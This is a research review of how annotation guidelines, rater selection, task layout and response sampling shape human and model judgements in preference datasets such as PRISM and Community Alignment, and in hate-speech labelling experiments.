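Ziegler and colleagues thought some of the disagreement came from the form of the question. A rater who has to pick the best of four flawed summaries must decide whether an omission is worse than a clumsy sentence, and honest raters will disagree. They suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary instead. Two raters might name different problems as the most important, but each would probably accept that the other had found a real one.

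Raters for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022, judged whether a reply broke a particular rule, such as a rule against threatening statements or one against financial advice. Coyne treats these raters as sources of evidence, because whether a reply breaks a rule looks like a matter of fact. DeepMind wrote the rules, so a rater could report that a reply gave financial advice but had no say in whether that should count against it. This makes Sparrow an example of what Röttger and colleagues call the prescriptive paradigm, which this report calls objective.

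Item-by-item rubrics go further by giving each prompt its own checklist. For the brother who refused the loan, the checklist might include whether the answer tells him what to say to his mother and whether it acknowledges that his sister may be hurt. Two raters who disagree about which answer is better could easily agree on both items. But someone still has to decide how much each item counts. Whoever gives five points to the first and one to the second decides for every rater that practical advice matters more than sympathy.

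Some developers now also publish their overall standard. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe at length how the companies want their models to behave. What raters see on the screen may differ from these documents, and someone still has to turn the general principles into questions about particular answers.

### When a language model applies the standard

Developers increasingly use another language model as the rater. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge responses. This costs far less than hiring raters. However, while a human rater with a vague instruction can ask about it in the chat room or learn from the researchers' corrections, a model that receives only the question "Which answer is better?" will favour whatever its earlier training taught it to. Its answers may be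 very consistent without following a standard the developers chose. Developers could train the judging model on labelled examples instead, but then they need a standard for labelling the examples.

Coyne points out that designers choose the principles in a written standard, but the model interprets the words using what it learned from its training text. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles instead, but the model still interprets them.

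*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested how much written guidelines help. Models had to mark the names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts and assign each one a type. In one condition they received a minimal instruction, the list of types and the output format, and in the other they received the original guidelines written for human annotators. The researchers compared the results with existing expert labels on 100 abstracts per dataset, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a term or marks something it shouldn't.

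| Dataset | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.40 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.55 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| BioRED (several kinds of term) | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.53 |

Guidelines helped every model on every dataset, but the gains were much larger on NCBI Disease. Kim and colleagues think the models mostly had the medical knowledge but lacked the dataset's conventions. That would fit the larger gains, because NCBI Disease separates specific diseases from classes of disease and from disease names that merely modify another noun, and nobody could work out the exact boundaries from the labels alone.

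The models also had to be able to apply the guidelines. Given the same guidelines on NCBI Disease, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.55 and its non-reasoning model scored 0.29.

Kim and colleagues then automated the revision step. A model labelled ten abstracts, found its most common type of error, and added a general rule to the guidelines to prevent it. The process repeated until the score stopped improving. In one round with GPT-5, a new rule about conditions that appear in lists, as in "patients with anaemia and rash", cut one kind of omission from seven cases to one. Such rules could also cause new errors, and the full process raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.03.

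This is good evidence that a model needs the written conventions to reproduce labels that people made under them. It is weaker evidence about judging chatbot responses, because an abstract has expert labels to compare against, while the family dispute has no correct answer until somebody chooses a standard.

### Whose standard do the raters apply?

Developers who want raters to apply one standard influence the data through the guidelines and, less visibly, through their choice of raters. Selecting raters who agree with the researchers on a screening test favours people who share the researchers' views, even on questions the guidelines don't cover. Those raters may then agree with each other on such questions, which makes the guidelines look more complete than they are.

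The remaining group can also be small. About half of WebGPT's data came from five contractors. If those five shared a habit, such as trusting newspapers more than blogs, it could have shaped much of what the reward model learned about reliable sources without appearing in the instructions.

When the guidelines don't cover a case and selecting raters hasn't produced agreement, some raters will guess what the designers want. Others will use their own taste or whichever check is fastest, as Ziegler's raters may have done with copying. Precise wording doesn't always prevent this. Kirk and colleagues cite a Baidu chatbot project that gave raters precise definitions of qualities such as coherence and engagingness but still reported low agreement.

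Raters can also follow a clear standard that doesn't capture what users want. WebGPT's questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple, original explanations, but simplicity and originality weren't among the criteria. Nakano and colleagues worried about this when they compared the model's answers with the forum's most popular ones. For that test, they removed the citations and gave minimal instructions to new contractors who had never seen the detailed ones. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues trusted this result less than their guided comparisons, partly because they couldn't tell which criteria the contractors had used.

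## Why do some researchers leave guidelines out, and how much influence remains?

The WebGPT team put less trust in the judgements of contractors who had read no criteria. Other researchers withhold criteria on purpose, because they want to learn what people prefer before being told what to look for. Researchers took this approach for two public datasets. A team led from the University of Oxford collected PRISM in late 2023, and Meta collected Community Alignment in 2025.

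### How the two collections worked

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person began with a survey, using sliders to show how far they agreed with statements about chatbots, such as "it is important that responses are factual and informative". They also wrote instructions for an ideal model and described their own values.

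Each person then held six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything. For another two, the researchers asked raters to choose a subject that was important to them or represented their values, and suggested work, religion, family, politics and culture. The last two had to be about something controversial, or something on which people in the rater's community, culture or country would disagree. This produced 8,011 conversations.

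The rater typed an opening message and saw replies from up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21. They scored each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but never displayed it. The conversation then continued with only the highest-scoring model, which gave two replies at every later turn, and the rater scored both. Afterwards, the rater judged that model on a list of qualities, rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice, and wrote a comment on what an ideal conversation would have looked like.

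PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. The researchers also write that they sought to "minimally influence" participants, but that phrase refers to the choice of topics and prompts, and they make an exception for the three conversation types. An appendix blurs the distinction between influencing ratings and influencing topics, because it gives the absence of rating guidelines as an example of the researchers' aim to influence how people interacted with the models as little as possible. The two are separate, since a study can leave ratings free while steering what people talk about, as PRISM openly did.

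*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. In each comparison, they chose a favourite from four responses. They began with opening prompts from a fixed list, so that several people would judge responses to the same prompt, and later wrote their own.

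These raters did receive written instructions. Under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", Zhang and colleagues told them to rely solely on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value. Under "No External Influence", they warned against social media trends and news articles. The "Ranking Criteria" were how well a response matched the rater's "personal preferences, values, and interests". When raters wrote their own prompts, the team used PRISM's request to choose a subject connected with their values.

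| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Opening prompts | Written by raters, within a conversation type | From a fixed list, then written by raters |
| Responses on offer at the first turn | Up to four, from different models | Four, all from one model |
| What raters recorded | A slider position for each response | Their favourite of the four |
| Criterion for a good response | None | Fit with the rater's own preferences, values and interests |

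The Community Alignment instructions tell raters to use their own judgement but don't specify what a good response contains. This makes the dataset a clear example of the subjective paradigm, perhaps clearer than PRISM, because raters know that the researchers want their own views. The warning about news articles is harder to follow, because raters can't remove the influence of what they have read from their opinions on topics such as immigration.

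Zhang and colleagues also checked their raters. Everyone completed ten training tasks, and about 9 per cent of training tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, a user asks for a school science essay, and the irrelevant responses concern a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Raters explained their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low in quality. The team removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks. The attention tests don't impose any taste on raters, but the audits are less neutral, because a rater who expects their reasons to be graded may favour the response that is easiest to defend in writing.

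### Guessing what the researcher wants

People in a study tend to work out what it is for and behave accordingly. The psychologist Martin Orne called the cues they pick up "demand characteristics". In a 1962 paper, he described asking acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They typically replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?" when given the same request.

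Cues other than instructions can also influence how people respond. In 1964 Orne and Karl Scheibe left people alone in an ordinary room for four hours. Some had first given a medical history and received a panic button, while others had learned that they were in a control group. Those with the panic button showed more of the symptoms associated with sensory deprivation, although the room was the same.

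Anchoring is a narrower effect, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. After watching it stop, people estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent for those who saw 10 and 45 per cent for those who saw 65.

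Survey researchers found that answer options can have a similar influence. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. About 16 per cent reported more than two and a half hours when that was the highest option on the scale, compared with about 38 per cent when the scale started at "up to two and a half hours". Respondents apparently took the range of options as a sign of what was normal.

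Annotation guidelines are a much stronger cue than a wheel or a scale. A rater who has read that good answers show empathy will look at the two answers to the brother who refused the loan and know which one the researcher expects to win. Guidelines are meant to have this effect in the objective paradigm, but in the subjective paradigm it spoils the data, because the researcher measures a preference that the guidelines helped to produce.

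Kirk and colleagues hid the number on PRISM's rating slider to stop raters from anchoring on a score or tying their scores in one conversation to those in another. This is a modest precaution, because raters can still see where the slider is. Community Alignment addresses demand characteristics more directly by instructing raters to disregard what the company might value.

Without guidelines, raters still guess what the people who commissioned the task want. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a method for documenting crowdsourced datasets, reviews research on how crowdworkers deal with these commissioners. Workers tend to assume that commissioners know more than they do, because commissioners supply the data and the labels. So when a task is ambiguous, workers try to judge as the commissioner would, often with little idea of what the data is for. They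 also have practical reasons to do this. In one survey the paper cites, 94 per cent of crowdworkers had done work that the commissioner rejected or didn't pay for.

Leaving out the guidelines removes the researcher's explicit standard but not the rater's wish to please. Raters may still guess what the researcher wants, only less accurately. Telling them to use their own judgement, as Zhang and colleagues did, seems better than giving no instruction, although telling them to ignore the company may also remind them that it is watching. Finding out how well the instruction works would require comparing raters who receive it with raters who don't.

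### Recording differences between people

Both teams wanted to preserve disagreement that guidelines would suppress, so they stored each rating with the rater's ID and details such as age and gender.

PRISM's survey suggests that people agree about some of the qualities they want in a model and disagree about others. Participants mostly agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. When they rated whether a model should reflect their own values, the average was 54 and the answers were spread widely across the scale. A guideline about values would therefore have overruled many more of these people than a guideline about accuracy.

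Kirk and colleagues found that preferences also differed among people who asked the models the same thing, as in a cluster of conversations that opened with "Does God exist?", half of them from religious participants and half from irreligious ones.

PRISM's ratings are hard to compare because most of its raters asked about different things. If one person scores a reply about abortion at 40 and another scores a reply about pasta at 80, the gap could come from the raters, the subjects, the models or the wording of the replies. It could also come from how people use the slider, since some use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They chose a slider partly because it encouraged subjectivity, but in hindsight they thought it might have been wiser to have people rank the responses, either instead of scoring them or as well.

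Community Alignment was built to reduce this confusion. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different raters' choices among the same four responses. However, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the candidate prompts and told it to avoid politics, mental health, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could raise these subjects in their own messages, but then they were usually the only person judging the replies. The best-controlled comparisons between people therefore leave out many of the subjects on which people disagree most.

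### Finding qualities nobody had listed

Designers can only write criteria for qualities they think of. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend asking annotators broad questions when researchers can't reliably say what a task requires, or can't check whether a response provides it. Designers can probably name the few qualities needed in a model that only summarises fiction, but probably not all those needed in a general chatbot.

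One PRISM participant complained that the model never asked questions, and that "a conversation is a back and forth". A guideline writer thinking about accuracy and tone could easily have missed that. Consistent with this complaint, replies ending in a question mark tended to score higher.

But only the comment explained why questions mattered. Discovery seems to depend less on leaving out guidelines than on letting people write in their own words. Both datasets include such writing. PRISM has a comment averaging 29 words for each conversation, and Community Alignment has explanations for 44 per cent of its comparisons.

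Even free-text answers may not reveal values that researchers didn't expect. Before designing their main survey, Zhang and colleagues recruited about 200 people in each of five countries to judge sets of chatbot responses. Anyone who disliked all the responses could describe a better one, and everyone wrote their own ideal replies to four further prompts. The researchers had already selected four value dimensions from earlier social science, and they read the answers partly to see whether people cared about anything else. They then kept all four dimensions and gave priority to two. Their selection may have been good, but they acknowledge that the exercise could have missed values that appeared in neither the prepared responses nor the participants' answers.

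### Who gets to define harm?

Some researchers leave a term undefined because they don't think they should be the ones to define it. The usual example is Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who published Anthropic's red-teaming data in 2022. As Kirk and colleagues quote them, they didn't define "harmful" because it is "a complex and subjective concept", and let participants judge for themselves.

In the same year, Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, largely let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, but for a different reason. Their stated goal was to test whether their training techniques worked, not to define the words. This is closer to dividing up the work than to doubting their authority to define the terms. That justification weakens once other developers train products on the data, because the crowdworkers' interpretations can then affect how those products behave.

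When developers leave "harmful" undefined, raters decide what it means with each judgement, and the developers still choose the raters. According to Zhang and colleagues, 115 people contributed to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but 28 of them supplied most of the judgements. As with WebGPT's five main contractors, the habits of a few people could shape what a model learns.

The developers still have a good deal of power. They chose to ask about harm rather than, say, dullness, and they decided what to do with the answers. The raters therefore have influence, but not authority in Coyne's sense.

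### Can instructions be too specific?

The reasons so far concern whose view the data should contain. Díaz and colleagues also claim that very specific instructions don't improve the quality of responses on subjective tasks.

The claim appears in an invented case study showing how to fill in their documentation form. In it, a team wants 20,000 tweets labelled on a four-point toxicity scale. The team defines toxic as "rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion" and deliberately leaves the definition somewhat open. It tells raters to expect disagreement and to use their best personal judgement.

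This is weak support for dropping guidelines. The case is hypothetical, so it contains no results. For the claim itself, Díaz and colleagues cite an essay by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who list the value of detailed guidelines among seven "myths" of human annotation. The claim also covers only *overly* specific instructions, which makes it hard to dispute and hard to apply.

The imaginary team also uses some guidelines. Its members label 50 tweets each to see where the definition causes trouble, run several pilots with different wording, and keep the version that confuses raters least. They then exclude anyone who doesn't mark certain tweets as toxic, because they consider those tweets unambiguous. The team therefore has a partial standard, which it enforces by screening raters. It also acknowledges that some raters will give the answers they think it wants, as fast as they can.

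Díaz and colleagues' general advice is more balanced than the case study. They recommend clear and unambiguous instructions, partly because unclear ones cost workers their pay. When a dataset is meant to capture a platform's policy, they suggest developers may want to stop raters from relying on personal experience. For subjective tasks, they support a short definition with an explicit invitation to disagree, which is closer to Community Alignment than to giving no instructions.

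### How much did PRISM's design steer people?

PRISM's designers hoped to have little influence on topics beyond setting the conversation types, but the types had a large effect. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by meaning. It assigned 70 per cent to 22 topics and left the rest as outliers. The researchers then tested whether each topic was more common under one conversation type, allowing for the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth.

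| Conversation type | Topics that became more common |
|---|---|
| Unguided | Popular culture, recipes and cooking, travel recommendations |
| About the rater's values | Managing relationships, job searches, religion and spirituality |
| Controversial | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

Conversation type was significantly linked to every topic except climate change. A one-sentence instruction was enough to shift conversations from topics such as recipes to topics such as abortion. By comparison, only 11 per cent of the coefficients for personal characteristics were significant.

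Kirk and colleagues intended this effect because they wanted conversations on which people would disagree, but it means PRISM can't show what people would ask a chatbot on their own. Only the unguided conversations come close, and even then participants had just written down their core values and knew they would have to discuss something controversial. The guidance also affected the ratings indirectly, since the models' rankings changed with the type of conversation.

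The list of qualities is a less obvious influence. Participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency, safety, creativity and several other qualities before their first conversation with a model, and saw the same list after every conversation. Nobody told them to apply it, but it could have drawn their attention to qualities they would otherwise have ignored. Their survey ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices, which suggests that they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers, though the list could still have affected what they noticed.

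Kirk and colleagues also shaped the replies by instructing the models to use no more than 50 words, so that length wouldn't sway the ratings and participants wouldn't tire. Most models exceeded this limit, and replies averaged 89 words. Length therefore still varied, but a participant who wanted a thorough answer to a hard question was unlikely to see one.

Finally, the rules of the conversation gave participants a reason to score dishonestly. Because the top-scoring model stayed for the rest of the conversation, participants might reward an offensive or eccentric reply to see what the model would do next. Kirk and colleagues say they can't exclude this. Guidelines might not have prevented it, but they would have made it easier to call such a score a mistake.

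### Choosing from what the models offer

A rater can express a preference only between the responses on the screen, a problem familiar to survey researchers. In 1987 Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. When people answered in their own words, about 2 per cent mentioned one of these four problems: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When the question listed those four, 60 per cent chose one of them, even though they could name something else.

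Chatbot raters usually can't suggest a reply of their own. Suppose all four replies to the brother gently assure him that he is entitled to set boundaries. A rater who thinks a man should help pay for his sister's wedding can only pick the least bad reply, and the dataset will record a preference about how to talk about boundaries. Rewording the question wouldn't reveal the rater's actual view.

To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues used two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and individual freedom.

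The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, and each person judged replies to 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60. For each prompt, they chose between a standard reply from Meta's Llama model and three selected replies. On these two dimensions, two of the selected replies leaned towards opposite ends and the third was balanced. Each choice of a selected reply scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's position was their average score. People in every country were spread widely around the middle.

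The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which way each reply leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. To measure the overlap between people and models, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both.

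The figure probably overstates the gap. People could choose the balanced reply and score 0.5, but GPT-4o nearly always had to pick a side, so a model that leaned slightly but consistently towards secular values would score close to 1. The main analysis also excluded every case where someone preferred the standard Llama reply, and in those cases people were content with what a model would normally say. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels only 80 to 91 per cent of the time.

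The similarity of the replies is easier to accept because it is visible in the text. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's ordinary replies began "Of course!" and then asked what was on the user's mind. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four replies in the usual way, by running a model repeatedly with some randomness in its word choice. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values, and 30 per cent contained one that leaned towards survival values. More randomness didn't reliably make the values more varied, since a model can phrase the same attitude in many ways. Language made some difference, with several models moving towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

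PRISM's participants had up to four different models to choose from, which should have given them more variety, but developers had already trained these models on human preferences. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented them from observing how some groups would react to a wider range of behaviour. Earlier guidelines and raters had therefore influenced the responses participants saw, even though the participants themselves rated without guidelines.

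### Making the options differ

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose generating the four responses together, so that including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. One simple way to do this is to ask a single model for four responses that "represent diverse values". When GPT-4o was asked this way about procrastination, one reply suggested that the user might need a break or some human connection, and another offered to talk through the unfinished task. The share of response sets with a traditional option rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival option rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

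To test whether the extra variety mattered, the researchers paired PRISM's opening prompts with three different sets of responses. GPT-4o simulated a rater with a fixed preference for one value, and its choices became training data. The researchers then measured how often the trained model's answers expressed that value more strongly than the original model's. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that training had no effect. The table gives the results for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns directly from preference pairs.

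| Value that the simulated rater preferred | One model, ordinary sampling | PRISM's original responses, from 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual methods fail to learn these preferences from PRISM's responses. "Fail" is a little strong for 62 or 63 per cent, but one model asked for variety clearly produced more useful options than 21 models answering independently. This was true in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size that they tested. Because GPT-4o made all the choices and also judged the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from a particular set of options, but not how real people would have chosen.

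For Community Alignment, the team applied the remedy with a single Llama model. The first turn of each conversation offered three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary one, and every later turn offered four varied ones. This gives raters more to choose from, but it also influences them in a new way, because the range of choices now depends on which values Llama includes in its responses. If Llama omits a position or expresses it badly, raters still can't choose a good statement of it. Zhang and colleagues accept that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem, because they tested the remedy on only two dimensions of value.

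Contrast between replies can also influence what raters judge. When four replies to a remark about procrastination differ mainly in their attitude to work, the rater can see what interests the researchers and may start judging attitudes rather than, say, humor. Some of the disagreement in the data could then come from how the researchers arranged the choice. Narrow options could instead hide disagreement, because raters with quite different views may have no way to show it.

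## Do guidelines change only how far raters agree, or also what they answer?

PRISM and Community Alignment each gave all their raters the same instructions for judging responses, so neither dataset can show how different instructions would have changed the raters' answers. Testing that requires randomly assigning raters to different instructions and having them all judge the same items. Several teams have done this or something close to it, but mostly with social media posts rather than chatbot responses.

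### Sixty raters and 200 posts

Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment to illustrate the difference between their two paradigms. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in the same order.

The own-view group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had instructions to disregard what other people might think. The full-guidelines group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and could open a detailed document containing those criteria. The short-definition group answered the same question as the full-guidelines group, but had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one.

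| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Chance agreement these imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% |

The last column comes from solving the kappa formula for expected agreement:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

For the own-view group, this gives a chance agreement of (0.739 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.67. These raters' agreement was about 6.5 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 33. For raters with full guidelines, agreement was about 22 points above chance, out of a possible 29.

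Twenty raters average about 73 per cent agreement if every post splits them 17 to 3, and 90 per cent if every post splits them 19 to 1, so the full-guidelines group was usually close to unanimous.

Asking about a standard instead of a feeling doesn't by itself explain the high agreement under full guidelines. Raters given only a short definition also had to apply a standard, and they agreed about as little as the people who gave their own opinions. These two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided them, which supports the idea that raters with little guidance fall back on their own views. The short definition leaves room for this because each rater still has to decide what counts as "abusive".

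The comparison has a small flaw because, according to the prompts in the article's appendix, only the full-guidelines group was told that the researchers wanted objective judgements and that raters should disregard their feelings. This instruction may have contributed to the rise in agreement, though probably not much, because a rater who sets feelings aside still needs something else to judge by. The experiment can't separate the instruction's effect from that of the guidelines.

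Röttger and colleagues also chose posts that were likely to cause disagreement, using only those that had split three raters two to one in an older hate speech collection. They put ten men and ten women in each group to make disagreement more likely. Guidelines would have less effect in an ordinary sample, where many posts are obviously hateful or obviously harmless.

The experiment gives much less evidence about whether guidelines changed the answers. Röttger and colleagues report agreement but not how many posts each group called hateful. The figures for chance agreement give a partial answer, because with two labels they depend only on how often raters used each one. Chance agreement of 67 per cent means that raters used one label about 80 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent means about 83 per cent. If the more common label was the same in every group, the overall split between labels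 hardly changed. Answers on individual posts could still have changed a lot, since two groups can each call 40 posts hateful but choose different posts.

### A definition that changed the answers but not the agreement

An earlier and smaller experiment did report the answers. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the European refugee crisis. They randomly gave each person one of two surveys, one with Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet and the other with no definition.

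| | With Twitter's definition | Without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Tweets that Twitter should ban | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in bans was statistically significant. Without a definition, people sometimes called a tweet hate speech but would not ban it. This almost never happened among people who saw the definition, who gave different answers to the two questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues think participants partly aligned their own opinion with the definition. The close match between the answers may also have a simpler cause, since the definition was a list of things that Twitter forbids. Anyone who had just said that a tweet fitted it had nearly answered the question about banning.

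The definition changed what people recommended, but their agreement stayed low. Ross and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, and did not consistently rise when people saw the definition. Agreement was also low in Röttger's short-definition group. A definition of a sentence or two may change people's answers without settling the cases they disagree on. The size of the change is uncertain because the study had so few people and tweets.

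### Reporting facts and finding a breach

A developer who wants to enforce a rule can ask raters whether an item breaks it, or ask only about the facts the rule depends on and work out the verdict from their answers. For example, if a dress code bans short skirts and a rater says a photograph shows a short skirt, the developer can conclude that the outfit breaks the code. The two methods should give the same result.

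Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that guidelines also change what raters answer. They invented four rules, each with three features, any one of which was enough to break the rule. For each rule they gathered 2,000 photographs or online comments, and 20 people judged every item by each labeling method. In all, they recruited 3,373 people on Mechanical Turk.

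People in the factual group saw the three features but not the rule, and said whether each feature was present. If a person ticked any of them, the researchers recorded a breach. People in the rule group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict.

| Rule | Features that break it | How much more often the factual route found a breach |
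|---|---|---|
| Dress code for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Less than 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Less than 8 points |

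The two groups differed most often where the facts were debatable. Their verdicts differed significantly on 63 per cent of the meals that had divided the factual group, compared with 38 per cent of all the meals. For comments, they differed significantly on only 3.5 per cent overall.

Part of the gap could arise because someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes. That can't explain all of it, because the rule group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The gap also doesn't seem to come from the factual group not knowing what the answers were for. When Balagopalan and colleagues ran another version that told people the purpose, for instance that they were checking whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", a significant difference remained for every rule.

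The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody, but they didn't test this. The explanation doesn't fit the results well, because the gap was wider for plates of food than for photographs of people whose clothes might get them into trouble.

The researchers did not assign people to the groups strictly at random. They released batches of work for each group one after another, and blocked anyone who had done one version from doing another. People online at different times could have differed in some relevant way. The gap persisted when the researchers allowed for details such as age and gender, which they had for some participants.

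### What the gap does to a classifier

To see whether the difference mattered in practice, Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers, models that sort items into categories, on each group's answers. They tested these on new items, using the rule group's verdicts as the correct answers. Classifiers trained on the factual group's answers were less accurate for all four rules, and more likely to report a breach where the rule group had found none. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

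For forum comments, training on the rule group's verdicts instead of the factual labels improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model and keeping the factual labels improved it by 2.1 per cent. This comparison is rough because results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

This test favours the classifiers trained on the rule group's verdicts, because it treats those verdicts as correct. That assumption makes sense for a developer who wants to reproduce the decisions people would make, but one who thinks people enforce the rule too leniently might prefer the stricter classifier.

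The result also matters for item-by-item rubrics, where developers combine raters' answers about separate features of a response. If raters behave as they did with meals and dogs, combining their answers will produce a harsher verdict than they would give if asked for one directly.

### Two meanings of "descriptive"

Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual answers "descriptive" and the rule group's answers "normative". These terms don't correspond to Röttger's descriptive and prescriptive paradigms. Descriptive collection in Röttger's sense invites raters to apply their own beliefs, whereas Balagopalan's factual group reported whether features the researchers had chosen were present. Balagopalan and colleagues say that both of Röttger's paradigms count as descriptive in their scheme, because both ask raters what a post is, not whether it violates a policy.

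A statement such as "descriptive labels produce harsher models" refers to answers to factual questions, not to raters' own views. The study shows that raters' answers depend on what they think the answer will decide, even when every version mentions the same features. It doesn't test guidelines against no guidelines, because both groups worked with features that the researchers had picked, and neither received a document explaining how much bare skin is "high" exposure or how big a "large" dog is.

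### The same definitions on different screens

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) kept the definitions the same and changed only the layout of the task. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific to label 3,000 tweets from the older collection that Röttger's team had used. Everyone first read a tutorial with definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and could reopen the definitions at any time. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task.

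| Version | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

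The share of tweets labeled hate speech varied by almost 7 percentage points between versions, and the share labeled offensive language by more than 7, even though every version covered the same tweets. Raters used each label least when both were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is the most common arrangement, because it needs fewer clicks. When raters went through all their tweets twice, they used each label more often if it came in the first round. Kern and colleagues think tiredness may have made the second round less reliable.

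They also compared each tweet's majority label across versions and found many differences. But only three people labelled each tweet in each version, so some majorities would have differed even if the screens had been identical.

The layout also had a modest effect on trained models. The team trained BERT, a text classifier, on the labels from each version and tested it on labels from all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's accuracy on tweets with a given label and tweets without it, ranged from 77.2 per cent after training on the one-screen version to 80.2 per cent after training on the two-screen version that asked about offensive language first. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1 to 70.4 per cent.

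Classifiers trained on labels from one layout did no better on that layout's labels than on labels from the others. If each layout had led raters to apply a different standard, we would expect each classifier to do best on labels from its own layout. The layouts seem to have changed how readily raters used a label more than what they meant by it.

All five groups in Kern's experiment had the same guidelines, so it can't show what happens without any. But researchers can also influence answers through screen layout, with or without guidelines.

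### Agreeing on the wrong thing

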